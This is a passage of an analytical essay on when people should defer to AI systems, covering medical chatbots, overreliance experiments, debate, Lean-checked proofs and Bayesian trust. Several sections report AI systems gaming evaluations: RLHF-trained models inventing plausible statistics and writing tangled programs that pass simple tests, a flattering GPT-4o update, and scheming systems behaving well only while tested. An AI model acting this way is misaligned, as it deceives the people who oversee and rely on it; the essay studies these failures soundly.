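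The second is entrenchment. In Lackey's example, the child raised by supremacists could at least notice contradictions in what her elders said. Lange worries that AI systems can shape what people see and believe without those people noticing, so they can't tell when their sources have become corrupt. This concern applies more directly to systems that choose people's news than to a chatbot that answers a question about a mole.

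The third is the loss of one's own grounds for belief. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis gets no other reasoning to replace it. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* (Schmidt, Putora and Fijten, 2025) argues that opaque AI undermines doctors' knowledge in high-stakes cases, even though such systems are often very accurate. A layperson loses less because she usually had few grounds to begin with.

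Lange's alternative is that users should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user has evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Lange calls this a total evidence view, but it resembles Grundmann's version of preemption more than he admits. Grundmann also lets people use other experts' opinions and reasons that the authority overlooked. Lange's rule requires the user to defer when none of the exceptions applies, and doesn't specify how she should weigh her ordinary reasons. Under a full total evidence view, her confidence could also depend on whether she and the system independently agreed. Lange's rule is easier to follow, but it works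 only if the user can recognise the exceptions.

### Which exceptions a patient can detect

Suppose a woman describes a mole to a chatbot, and it replies that the mole is probably harmless. To know whether the chatbot has been validated for questions like hers, she would have to know what tests it has passed. She can't tell from the fact that it answered, because general chatbots answer questions on almost any subject. Accuracy can also depend on the language she uses. *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?* (2025) notes that one medically trained model performed nearly as well as clinicians on case descriptions in English, but cites other studies in which accuracy differed between languages.

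Even a tool designed to check moles for cancer can be used outside its domain without any visible sign. Suppose it detects 90% of cancers and clears 90% of harmless moles. If 30% of patients referred to a clinic have cancer, a positive result there will be right 79% of the time. If only 1% of people who use the tool at home have cancer, a positive result will be right 8% of the time. The tool's error rates are the same in both places, so a home user could easily assume that a positive result means what it would in the clinic.

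Recurring errors are also hard for her to notice. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a physician-led study, tested each of four chatbots on 222 questions from patients. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% for Anthropic's Claude to 13% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama, and the share of problematic answers from 21.6% to 43.2%. Developers have since released newer models, so these rates may no longer hold, but such rates are still hard to measure. Someone would need a doctor to assess about 200 answers from each chatbot to have an 80% chance of telling a 5% rate from a 13% rate by the usual statistical standard. A patient asks far fewer questions and rarely learns which answers were wrong.

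She can detect disagreement more easily, by asking a doctor. It is harder to know whether the doctor is about as reliable as the chatbot. If each is right 90% of the time about whether a mole is cancerous, and their errors are independent, then when they disagree each is 50% likely to be right, and Lange is right that she should stop deferring. If one is right 95% of the time and the other 80%, she should still be 83% sure of the better one's answer, but she may not know which one is better.

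The patient is best placed to notice missing evidence because she knows what she told the chatbot. Lange suggests giving the system the new information and asking it to reassess. This is good advice if she reports what she has seen, such as a mole that hasn't changed in years, but riskier if she adds her own theory. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, found that false health claims in a prompt lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average, even when the prompt labelled the claims as unsupported. Between 9% and 38% of the models' answers changed. Rephrasing the question in everyday language instead of medical terms lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points.

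The same result means that she would be wrong to treat the chatbot's agreement as independent confirmation. If she writes that harmless moles never change and the chatbot then calls hers harmless, its answer may partly reflect her claim. She would also need to know which facts to mention, whereas a doctor would ask about them. A patient who doesn't know that a family history of skin cancer matters may never bring it up.

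### What institutions can detect for her

The patient may not have to find all the exceptions herself. A regulator can specify which patients a tool suits, a hospital can compare the tool's results with later biopsies, and researchers can put the same questions to several chatbots. They are good at finding domain mismatches and recurring errors, the two exceptions she is least able to detect. She can provide the facts about her own case and get a second doctor's opinion to check for disagreement.

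This reply works well for deference in general, because people rely on others to test drugs and aircraft too. It also answers part of the objection from opacity, because a tester can count how many of a system's verdicts were right without knowing how the system reached them. The patient then defers to the tester about the system's reliability, so she needs some reason to trust the tester. Her trust will mislead her if the institutions are all wrong together, as Lysenko's supporters in Soviet science were.

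Testing a chatbot helps a patient only if the findings affect what she sees. A report that the chatbot does badly on skin conditions is of little use if she never hears of it. The developer could make the chatbot decline such questions or send her to a doctor. Institutions would also have to repeat their tests when the model changes, and no test can cover everything that people ask a general chatbot. An error that depends on an unusual combination of illnesses may therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

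### Hesitation and reasons as signs of error

Lange argues that incoherence or logical errors expose unreliable human experts, while AI systems "do not exhibit hesitation, self-doubt, or accessible reasoning processes". That no longer describes chatbots, which often say they are uncertain and give reasons for their answers. It better describes an image classifier that returns only a label. Yet Lange thinks carefully tested imaging tools come closest to deserving deference, so apparently a system doesn't need to show hesitation if people have other ways to catch its mistakes.

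Expressions of doubt are useful only if wrong answers are more likely than right ones to include them. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 medical questions, gets 900 right, and expresses doubt about 10% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones.

| | Expresses doubt | Expresses no doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 90 | 810 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 60 |

When the chatbot expresses doubt, 31% of its answers are wrong, compared with 7% when it doesn't. Its doubt is therefore a helpful warning, but most of the wrong answers come without it. If the chatbot expressed doubt equally often about right and wrong answers, its doubt would not help the user judge which answers were wrong. She can't work out from a few conversations whether her chatbot's doubt is informative, though testers who know the right answers can.

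Written reasons can expose a mistake when the reader can follow them. A patient may notice that a chatbot has confused her age with her weight, or contradicted itself. But the reasons may not show how the system reached its answer. Bell quotes Walter Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who warn about systems that give fluent, persuasive answers without forming, testing and revising beliefs as people do. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that showing a system's reasoning can make people regard the system as intellectually superior and defer to it more. If so, seeing the reasoning could help an expert find a mistake but make a layperson less likely to look for one.

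In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources, and argues that chatbots present a new problem. Careless writing, for example, may put readers off an unreliable website, but a chatbot can be wrong in flawless prose. Lange's claim therefore needs revising. Chatbots do show signs that would suggest error in a human expert, but users can't assume that those signs mean the same thing in a chatbot.

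### Narrow tools and general chatbots

Lange concludes that few current systems deserve the deference he describes. To deserve it, a system needs sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on its reliability, and a way for users to learn when an exception applies. Narrow imaging tools can come close if they have passed rigorous clinical trials and give doctors a way to question odd results. He makes a similar claim about some specialised systems in finance and engineering that experts continuously audit.

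*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* suggests a similar standard. People have good reason to treat a technology as an authority when they understand well enough what it does. Most people understand a calculator this way. They don't need to know how its circuits work, but they know that it does arithmetic and can't advise them on buying a house. Users can't draw such a boundary for a chatbot. It may answer one medical question better than most doctors could and get the next badly wrong, even though both may look equally difficult to the person asking.

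So one figure for "AI accuracy" can't settle how much weight an answer deserves. If the patient trusts a well-tested tool as much as she trusted the dermatologist, then by the averaging formula the same verdict from the tool would raise her confidence that her mole is cancerous from 20% to 86.5%. If the verdict comes from a chatbot, and she is only 60% sure that it can judge better than she can, her confidence should rise to 62%. Either figure is a good reason to see a dermatologist.

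If the chatbot instead reassures her by putting the chance of cancer at 5%, and she is again 60% sure that it is better placed to judge, her own estimate should fall only to 11%. That is still too high for her to ignore the mole, so she should see a dermatologist even though the chatbot is probably right.

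## Whether users can tell when an AI system is right

A patient deciding whether to believe a chatbot about her mole can judge the answer by outward signs, such as how sure it sounds, how much it explains and whether it cites anything. She can also check the claim itself, if someone has made that easy enough. Both are ways to avoid overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. In experiments, outward signs have protected people poorly. Easier checks have worked better, but for many claims, nobody has found an easy check.

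### Confidence, length and stated doubt

When a language model answers a question, it gives each possible answer a probability, which users normally don't see. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with people's estimates of whether the model was right. The 301 participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o. Some questions were trivia, and others came from exams in subjects that few participants had studied.

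One way to score such estimates is to pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random and see how often the right one got the higher estimate. Guessing scores 50%. The models' hidden probabilities scored between 75% and 78%, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% or 60%. The hidden probabilities therefore held useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

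Longer explanations made people slightly worse at telling when the models were right, if they made any difference. When the researchers had the models write at different lengths, people trusted the long explanations more than the short ones, and the short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is A". But they scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the bare statements.

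Stated doubt worked better. People trusted an answer less when it began "I am not sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's hidden probability, people's confidence followed the model's accuracy more closely. This supports the earlier point that a chatbot's doubt is useful if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

Yet the better warnings did not improve people's own answers to the exam questions. People chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but had no better one to give. A patient who doubts an answer is better off if she can ask a dermatologist.

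The models in this experiment are old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions the models found hard, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which makes deferring to them safer on average but doesn't make the remaining mistakes easier to spot.

### Accepting wrong answers

People may also follow an AI system when they have better evidence in front of them. *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) describes a paid experiment in which merely knowing that advice came from an AI system led people to follow it against both the available information and their own assessment. This often cost them money and sometimes harmed other people. The effect may depend on the details of the task, since a simplified online version found no significant difference between advice from ChatGPT and advice from another participant.

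*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports studies that used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first study, 359 people tried seven such puzzles. Two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

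| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident in their performance, at 77% on average compared with 65% for people without a chatbot, although about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an answer with little scrutiny and treat it as their own judgement.

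The 80% figure overstates how much people deferred to the chatbot. Its wrong answers were the tempting ones, and people without a chatbot missed 54% of the puzzles anyway, so many who gave the chatbot's wrong answer would have made the same mistake alone. A better measure of the harm is the drop in the share of puzzles solved, from 45.8% without a chatbot to 31.5% when the chatbot was wrong. That drop is smaller than the gain from right answers, so people whose chatbot was wrong half the time still solved 51% of the puzzles, more than people without one. If they behaved the same way with other chatbots, consulting one would raise their score as long as it was right more than 36% of the time.

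Relying on the chatbot was therefore reasonable on average, but people failed to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and its users accept 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Then 91% of the answers they accept will be right, which is one percentage point better than if they had accepted every answer.

In the experiments on advice, by contrast, people typically moved less than halfway towards an adviser's estimate. One reason may be that they had to give their own answer before they saw the advice. Here people could choose whether to ask the chatbot, and could do so before thinking about the puzzle. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI system, for instance by having them decide before seeing its suggestion. These designs reduced overreliance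 more than explanations did, but people most disliked the designs that were most effective.

In Shaw and Nave's third study, some participants earned 20 cents and entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. If a chatbot were right 90% of the time, that much scrutiny would make the accepted answers 93% accurate. Because these participants received both money and feedback, the study can't show which made the difference. It does show that people could catch many of the mistakes. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, for example, a 10-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20, instead of the $1.10 stated in the puzzle. Yet even with money at stake and repeated feedback that the chatbot was unreliable,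 participants accepted more than half of its wrong answers.

The patient with a mole lacks both advantages. She has good reason to care about the answer, but she can't test it in her head and gets no feedback until a doctor examines her.

### Displayed reasoning

Many chatbots now show the steps by which they seem to have reached an answer, or a summary of those steps written by a smaller model. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that such displays can increase deference. Steps such as "I initially assumed X, but on reflection..." make a system look as if it thinks, but people defer to it only if they also believe that it thinks better than they do.

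This is an argument rather than an experiment, and most of its evidence concerns other kinds of explanation. In one study it cites, clinicians saw explanations that conflicted with medical facts, and some concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In another, by Xu and colleagues, explanations written by a language model made laypeople more inclined to follow an AI system's diagnosis of skin conditions, while experienced doctors, who had knowledge of their own to compare the explanations with, resisted the system's mistakes better.

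The paper concludes that developers should discourage models from giving users reasons. That goes too far, because protecting laypeople from reasons they can't use would also deprive the doctors, who can use them. But the evidence suggests that laypeople should not become more confident in an answer merely because it comes with reasons.

### When training rewards approval

Another weakness of outward signs is that training can change them. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers, then train it to produce answers that would earn high ratings. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, works well if raters can recognise good answers, but if they make systematic mistakes, the model can earn high ratings with answers that cause those mistakes.

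Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people can tell when an AI system is right. They used two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and one that wrote computer programs. Readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. Programmers had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers knew the right answers because other people had worked them out earlier without a time limit.

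After the training, people approved of the models' work more often, by 6 to 9 percentage points for the reading questions and 14 points for the programs, but the work was hardly any more correct. The researchers then looked only at questions that the models got wrong both before and after training. In one of two versions of the experiment, readers accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after it, and the other version gave a similar result. Programmers accepted 30% of the wrong programs before training and 48% after it.

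The raters were still making an effort, and the programmers among them spent slightly longer on each program than before. But the trained reading model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled programs that were hard to read but passed the few simple tests people usually tried. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, the models did become more accurate and misled people much less, so the problem came from the flawed reward and not from training in general.

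No list of warning signs is likely to stay useful when AI systems are trained on people's ratings of their answers, because this training will first change the signs that people rely on most. If raters distrust answers that contradict themselves, for example, training produces fewer contradictions, whether or not it produces fewer errors.

The models were tiny by current standards, and nobody has published the same before-and-after comparison for today's models. But related problems have appeared outside the laboratory. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering. The company later explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the training against flattery. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, notes that recent leading models sometimes follow a task's instructions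 literally but in ways nobody wanted, and he takes this as evidence that faulty feedback in training still shapes how models behave. Developers can avoid human raters' blind spots by having a computer mark the work, but the model may then learn to pass the marking without doing the work well.

### Making the claim cheaper to check

The rule in the first section is that a check is worthwhile only when the accuracy it adds is worth more than the time and effort it takes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) explain overreliance in nearly the same way in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people decide whether a check is worth the effort, and that explanations often failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments because most of them had not made checking easier. Some researchers had attributed those failures to ingrained biases.

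In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. In a small maze, people can find the exit themselves, so an explanation adds little. In a large one, tracing the route is tedious, and people tend to accept whatever exit the system suggests. If the system also highlights its route, they can follow the line and see whether it runs through a wall. Highlighting the route reduced overreliance on the system in hard mazes. Explanations that took more work to understand helped less. People also relied less on wrong answers when more money was at stake.

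Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps people decide well only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. An accurate account of how the system reached its answer is not enough. A mole-checking tool might truthfully report that it relied mostly on the mole's left edge, and the patient would still not know whether the mole was cancerous. Fok and Weld add that most decisions can't be easily verified whatever the explanation, which limits how much better explanations can help.

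Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found that explanations reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones, in apparent conflict with the maze studies. Their explanations listed the features behind a prediction, and a person can judge whether those features support the prediction only if she already knows a good deal about the question. To check a highlighted route through a maze, she only has to look for walls. Both results make sense if overreliance depends on how hard the answer is to check once an explanation is given, rather than on how hard the original problem was.

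By the same rule, an explanation can do harm. In the first section's example, a check that raised accuracy from 90% to 98% gained 8 and cost 20. An explanation that cuts the cost to 5 makes the check worthwhile. But if the explanation also leads the user to think the source is right 95% of the time, she will expect the check to gain only 3 and will skip it even at a cost of 5. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, long explanations raised people's confidence without giving them any new way to test the answer.

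### Citations and debates

When a chatbot cites a source, the user can usually check in a few minutes, without expertise, whether the source exists and supports the answer. She still has to decide whether to trust the source, but she can ask other people about the named author or institution.

Citations help users judge an answer only if they check them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers more when they had citations, even random ones, but those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking is also rare. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to its sources. Many of those who didn't click were probably asking about something trivial,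 and by the cost-benefit account they were right not to check. But a citation that nobody opens is just another outward sign of reliability, and it is easy to produce.

In a debate, two AI systems examine the evidence and argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which is right. Researchers hope that exposing a falsehood is easier than defending one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with questions about stories that the judges had not read. The debaters could read and quote the stories, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

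Genuine quotations probably explain much of this success. If one debater says that a character left before the murder, the other can quote a line that puts him in the room. The judge then has to read one sentence instead of a whole story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, used weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Judges did better with debate than when they consulted a single model that might be arguing for the wrong answer. Debate also clearly improved on the judge answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the debaters had no such advantage.

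Debate has also helped people judge real controversies. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) found that people judged claims about Covid-19 more accurately after two AI systems argued opposite sides than after a discussion with one. A patient could imitate this by asking a second chatbot to attack the first one's answer, though both may make the same mistakes. If the chatbots disagree about how to interpret a scan, she will have no quotation to read, so she may side with whichever argues better.

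### A proof that a computer has checked

Mathematics offers the clearest example of a check that takes less work. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that one of its models had written. Many, but not all, come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can write mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step.

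An ordinary proof is an argument for human readers that leaves out steps the author considers obvious. A referee may spend weeks deciding whether they are. In Lean, the author must supply every step, although software can find many of the routine ones. A small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, apart from the remote chance of a fault in the kernel or the computer. Nobody needs to trust the author, understand the idea behind the proof or even read it. Anyone who doubts the check can rerun it.

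Checking a proof by machine removes the weakness that Wen and colleagues found. Their models could write a wrong program that satisfied a hurried reader, but fluent prose and invented statistics have no effect on a proof checker's kernel, which rejects a false step however plausible it looks.

The reader must still check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, and a mismatch can be easy to miss. For example, the twin prime conjecture, one of the best-known unsolved problems in number theory, is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. Someone might write in Lean that for every whole number *n* there are two different primes *p* and *q*, both larger than *n*, such that *p* − *q* is at most 2. This is much weaker than the conjecture, because Lean defines the result of subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one as 0, so 11 − 101 counts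 as 0. Any two primes therefore meet the condition as long as *p* is the smaller, and the statement follows easily from the fact that there are infinitely many primes. Lean's kernel would rightly accept a short proof of it, and a reader who saw only the words "twin primes" and "verified in Lean" would think that the conjecture had been proved.

A theorem can also rest on assumptions that nothing satisfies. For example, Lean will accept a proof that every whole number strictly between 3 and 4 is both even and odd, because there is no such number to serve as a counterexample. Real cases would be harder to spot, because the impossible assumption might be hidden in a chain of definitions. Readers should also check that the author has not added an axiom that amounts to the result or used Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. This check takes seconds, because Lean can list the axioms a theorem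 depends on.

A formal proof does not show whether a result is new or interesting. To judge that, people still have to consult mathematicians who know the field.

Once Lean has checked a proof, a referee only has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the claims in the text. If that took two hours and checking an ordinary manuscript took 50, a hundred manuscripts would take 200 hours instead of 5,000. But a layperson can't tell whether the Lean version of a theorem means what the prose says, so she still has to defer to a mathematician about that, though no longer about the proof. If developers trained a model to get its manuscripts accepted in this way, the pressure to mislead would shift from the proof to the statement, so referees should spend their two hours checking the statement.

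The manuscripts without Lean proofs need the full 50 hours. Many of the model's other proofs passed, but how far that justifies trusting these depends on why they have no formal version. Lean's library may lack the definitions that a subject needs, which is not evidence against the proof. Or the model may have tried to formalise the argument and failed because a step was wrong. In the second case, the failures are concentrated in the group that nobody has checked, and the success of the checked group makes the unchecked proofs look more reliable than they are.

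### Judgements with little feedback

Strategy is much harder to check than mathematics. A government deciding whether to sign a treaty, or a company deciding whether to enter a market, will see what happens after its decision but never what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Good decisions can also turn out badly. Suppose a good adviser's recommendations succeed 60% of the time and a useless adviser's succeed 50% of the time. By the usual statistical standard, someone would need the results of nearly 200 decisions to have an 80% chance of telling them apart. Goldman considered track records the best evidence for choosing between experts, but a long enough record would take too long to build to help with most of the decisions that matter.

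Greenblatt considers what it would take to trust AI systems with such judgements. He uses "deferring" more broadly than philosophers do, to mean letting AI systems do nearly all the work of making later systems safe, dealing with other dangers and choosing the overall strategy. He thinks this would be very risky and that more time to prepare would be far better. But if developers are in a hurry, he thinks deferring is probably the best strategy available, because people will not be able to supervise systems much more capable than themselves.

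He requires that the systems not scheme (hide their own aims while appearing to cooperate) and that they let the people in charge correct them or shut them down. They must also put real effort into work that nobody can check, and do it well. This takes good judgement in subjects where feedback is poor, including confidence that matches their accuracy and a willingness to change their minds. They must keep these qualities while thousands of copies do the equivalent of decades of human work, without drifting into delusions or forming echo chambers among themselves.

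Greenblatt's rough target is a system whose judgement and effort match those of the best human experts on AI safety. He admits nobody knows whether this would be enough. He hopes a system that starts out good enough would make its successors more trustworthy, so the first one wouldn't need to be perfect.

Those experts disagree deeply with one another, which might suggest that even the best human judgement is not good enough. Greenblatt replies that poor choices among reasonable views would mostly slow the work, and that any plan that relies on human researchers has the same problem. The first reply is an estimate about a subject in which, by his own account, feedback is poor. The second is sound as a comparison with human researchers, but it does not show that the risk is low.

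### From tasks people can check to tasks they can't

Nobody can directly test an AI system on the hardest judgements, so the case for trusting it has to rest largely on its success elsewhere. Whether that success is evidence depends on what else could explain it. An honest system gives its best judgement on every question, but another system might have learned to produce whatever satisfies the people who check it. On tasks that people can check fully, the only way to satisfy them is to be right, so both systems do equally well. Someone who starts 50% sure that she has the honest one should still be 50% sure after it has passed a thousand of these tests. She has learned that it is capable, but not what it will do when no one can check.

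*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* describes a related mistake. People who see a model do one thing well often infer that it is generally competent, which may be a reasonable inference about a person. But a model that finds pneumonia on chest scans may be poor at finding rarer diseases on the same scans, and one that proves theorems may be poor at judging which of two governments is bluffing.

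Better tests would separate the two systems. Greenblatt suggests training a model with deliberately weak checks, then judging its work with much stronger checks not used in training. If the honest system passes 90% of the stronger checks and the other passes 60%, each pass multiplies the odds that the system is honest by 1.5. Someone who was 50% sure that the system was honest should be 88% sure after five independent passes. Researchers could repeat this with checks of different strengths to see how quickly the quality of a model's work falls as its training checks get weaker. They could then estimate how it would behave where even their best checks are weak.

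Wen and colleagues ran what was in effect a small test of this kind. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, then judged it with an average of 34 tests per program. The model had learned to do well on tests like the simple ones but was hardly any better at writing correct programs. Anyone who had seen only the simple tests would have concluded that the training had worked.

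Greenblatt also suggests keeping a well-understood field, such as a branch of physics, out of a model's training data and seeing whether the model makes sensible progress in it from an early stage. Researchers could also ask the model to reproduce unpublished research, or to make forecasts, which require some of the same judgement as strategy and can eventually be checked against events. These tests are more informative than exams because the model's training provides little guidance on the subject, but people can still check the results.

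These tests have limits. In philosophy or strategy, judging an answer is often no easier than producing one, so checking a project that would take people several years can also take years. Some subjects have no stronger check for researchers to hold back. Experts in them still disagree after thinking for longer, so a model that agrees with them may only have learned to repeat their mistakes. A scheming system might also recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Greenblatt assumes that researchers have ruled out scheming by other means. This is a large assumption, and the value of every test he describes depends on it.

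Success on checkable tasks is therefore some evidence about performance on uncheckable ones. This evidence is stronger when the tests closely resemble the judgements in question and when training could have done little to prepare the model to pass them. With present methods, it is still much weaker than a Lean proof. Greenblatt would therefore hand over tasks in stages. If AI systems proved trustworthy in research but not in strategy, people would keep making the strategic decisions and accept that this slowed everything down.

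## How beliefs held on authority respond to correction

Even an authority that has passed every available test will sometimes be wrong, and the people who believed it will then hold a false belief that they can't check. The correction may come from someone else's evidence or from the authority itself. People may keep a belief despite outside evidence but drop it when the authority does. For example, a party member may dismiss every economist who criticises the party's tax plan, then abandon the plan the day the leader does. People may also keep a belief after the authority drops it. A man who has collected his own reasons for fearing a vaccine may still fear it after the campaigner who first alarmed him recants.

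### Why believers stop trusting critics

Bayesian models of source reliability describe how people should respond to a source who may not know what he is talking about. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann treat a witness as either reliable or answering at random. Erik Olsson and Ulrike Hahn, each with colleagues, have studied people who revise their trust in a source and their belief in its claims at the same time.

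Suppose a critic denies a claim, and his listeners think he is equally likely to be reliable (right 90% of the time) or guessing (right half the time). If the claim is true, a reliable critic would deny it 10% of the time and a guesser 50%, so the overall chance of a denial is 30%. If the claim is false, those figures are 90% and 50%, so the overall chance is 70%. The denial should therefore cut each listener's odds on the claim to three-sevenths of what they were.

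After the critic denies the claim, a believer who was 95% sure of it is still 89% sure, as her odds fall from 19:1 to about 8:1. Her trust in the critic falls much further. She thinks a reliable critic had only a 14% chance of denying this claim and a guesser had a 50% chance, so she should now think it only 22% likely that he is reliable. The table compares her with two other listeners.

| | Confidence in the claim | Trust in the critic |
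|---|---|---|
| Believer | 95% → 89% | 50% → 22% |
| Neutral listener | 50% → 30% | 50% → 50% |
| Disbeliever | 5% → 2% | 50% → 63% |

All three had the same opinion of the critic before he spoke. They heard the same words and reasoned correctly, but now disagree about him. The believer will also take him less seriously on other subjects. If he next denies something she has no opinion about, her confidence in it should fall from 50% to 41%. It would have fallen to 30% if he had raised that subject first.

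Leaders can make this worse by discrediting critics in advance, a form of evidential preemption. If the leader had already convinced the believer that the critic had only a 10% chance of being reliable, the critic's denial would lower her confidence from 95% to 94%.

So far, she has judged the critic only by whether he agrees with her. If he also makes claims that she can check, she can judge him by whether those claims turn out to be right, which Hahn and colleagues distinguish from judging him by agreement. Each time he correctly answers a yes-or-no question whose answer she can see, the odds that he is reliable should rise by a factor of 1.8. After five right answers and no wrong ones, she should be 95% sure that he is reliable. If he then denied the disputed claim, her confidence in it would fall to 72%, and she would still be 84% sure that he is reliable.

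She should still end up at 72% if he denies the claim first and earns his record later, even though he says nothing more about the claim. A critic who at first fails to persuade someone can therefore still succeed by being right about things she can check herself, as long as she thinks they require the same kind of knowledge as the claim.

Even if she were certain that the critic was right 90% of the time, his denial would lower her confidence only to 68%, because she started at 95%. Whether her resistance is reasonable depends mostly on how she became 95% sure. If she got there by counting her friends' agreement repeatedly, she made her mistake before the critic spoke.

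### Excuses for an oracle

Some communities rely on authorities that rarely face a clear test. In *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937), the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described how the Azande of central Africa consulted a poison oracle about questions such as who had bewitched a sick relative. The operator fed poison to a chicken, and its death or survival gave the answer. He then fed poison to another chicken with the meanings of death and survival reversed, so the two answers agreed only if one bird died and the other lived. When the answers conflicted, the Azande might say that someone had gathered the wrong plant, broken a taboo or bewitched the oracle.

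Polanyi (1952), in *The Stability of Beliefs*, used the Azande to explain how a system of beliefs survives contrary evidence. Believers answer each objection separately, using parts of the system that it doesn't challenge, and they can produce more explanations when needed. No rival idea develops, because any one contrary fact is too little to support it. Polanyi thought that scientists also protect their theories in these ways, and that they are often right to do so.

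Other researchers have recorded similar excuses. In *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices* (2021), Hong and Henrich write that the Santal of South Asia planted twigs to locate witches, and when the twigs gave different results, people suspected a witch was hiding. In *Understanding Interpretations of and Responses to Childhood Fever*, parents and other carers in Malawi said that a traditional healer might fail to cure a bewitched child because he was a fake or because the spirits had decided the child would not recover.

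When a diviner gets something wrong, a client can reasonably blame him rather than divination. Suppose she is 95% sure that divination works in skilled hands and 70% sure that her diviner is skilled. If both are true, he will be right 90% of the time. Otherwise, he will be right half the time by luck. After one wrong answer, her confidence in his skill should fall from 70% to 36%, but her confidence in divination should fall only from 95% to 89%. She doubts his skill more because she was less sure of it to begin with. Likewise, a patient who gets a wrong diagnosis loses more trust in the doctor than in medicine.

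But the excuse shouldn't preserve her confidence in divination forever. If she consults ten different diviners and five are wrong, her confidence should drop to 74%, and it would keep falling if the pattern continued. Polanyi's account therefore doesn't fully explain why belief in an oracle lasts for generations. People may forget each failure once they have excused it, or they may never hear about most of them.

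The classic account of the Azande may also make their beliefs seem too orderly. Geschiere's *Rereading Witchcraft, oracles, and magic among the Azande, fifty-five years later* contrasts Evans-Pritchard's system of explanation with the uncertainty and disorder that more recent studies of witchcraft emphasise. People who seem to be able to explain every failure may have more private doubts than their explanations suggest.

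### Failures that go unreported

Hong and Henrich argue that people consult diviners mainly because they want accurate information, and their fieldwork supports this. They spent four months among the Yi and the Wa, two farming peoples in southwestern China who also have access to hospitals. Nearly all of the 76 villagers they interviewed thought that some diviners were better than others. People sought second opinions, as they would from doctors, and felt surer when two diviners agreed. When Hong and Henrich asked 47 Yi adults how often divination and magic work, the average answer was 64% of the time, and only 9% said never.

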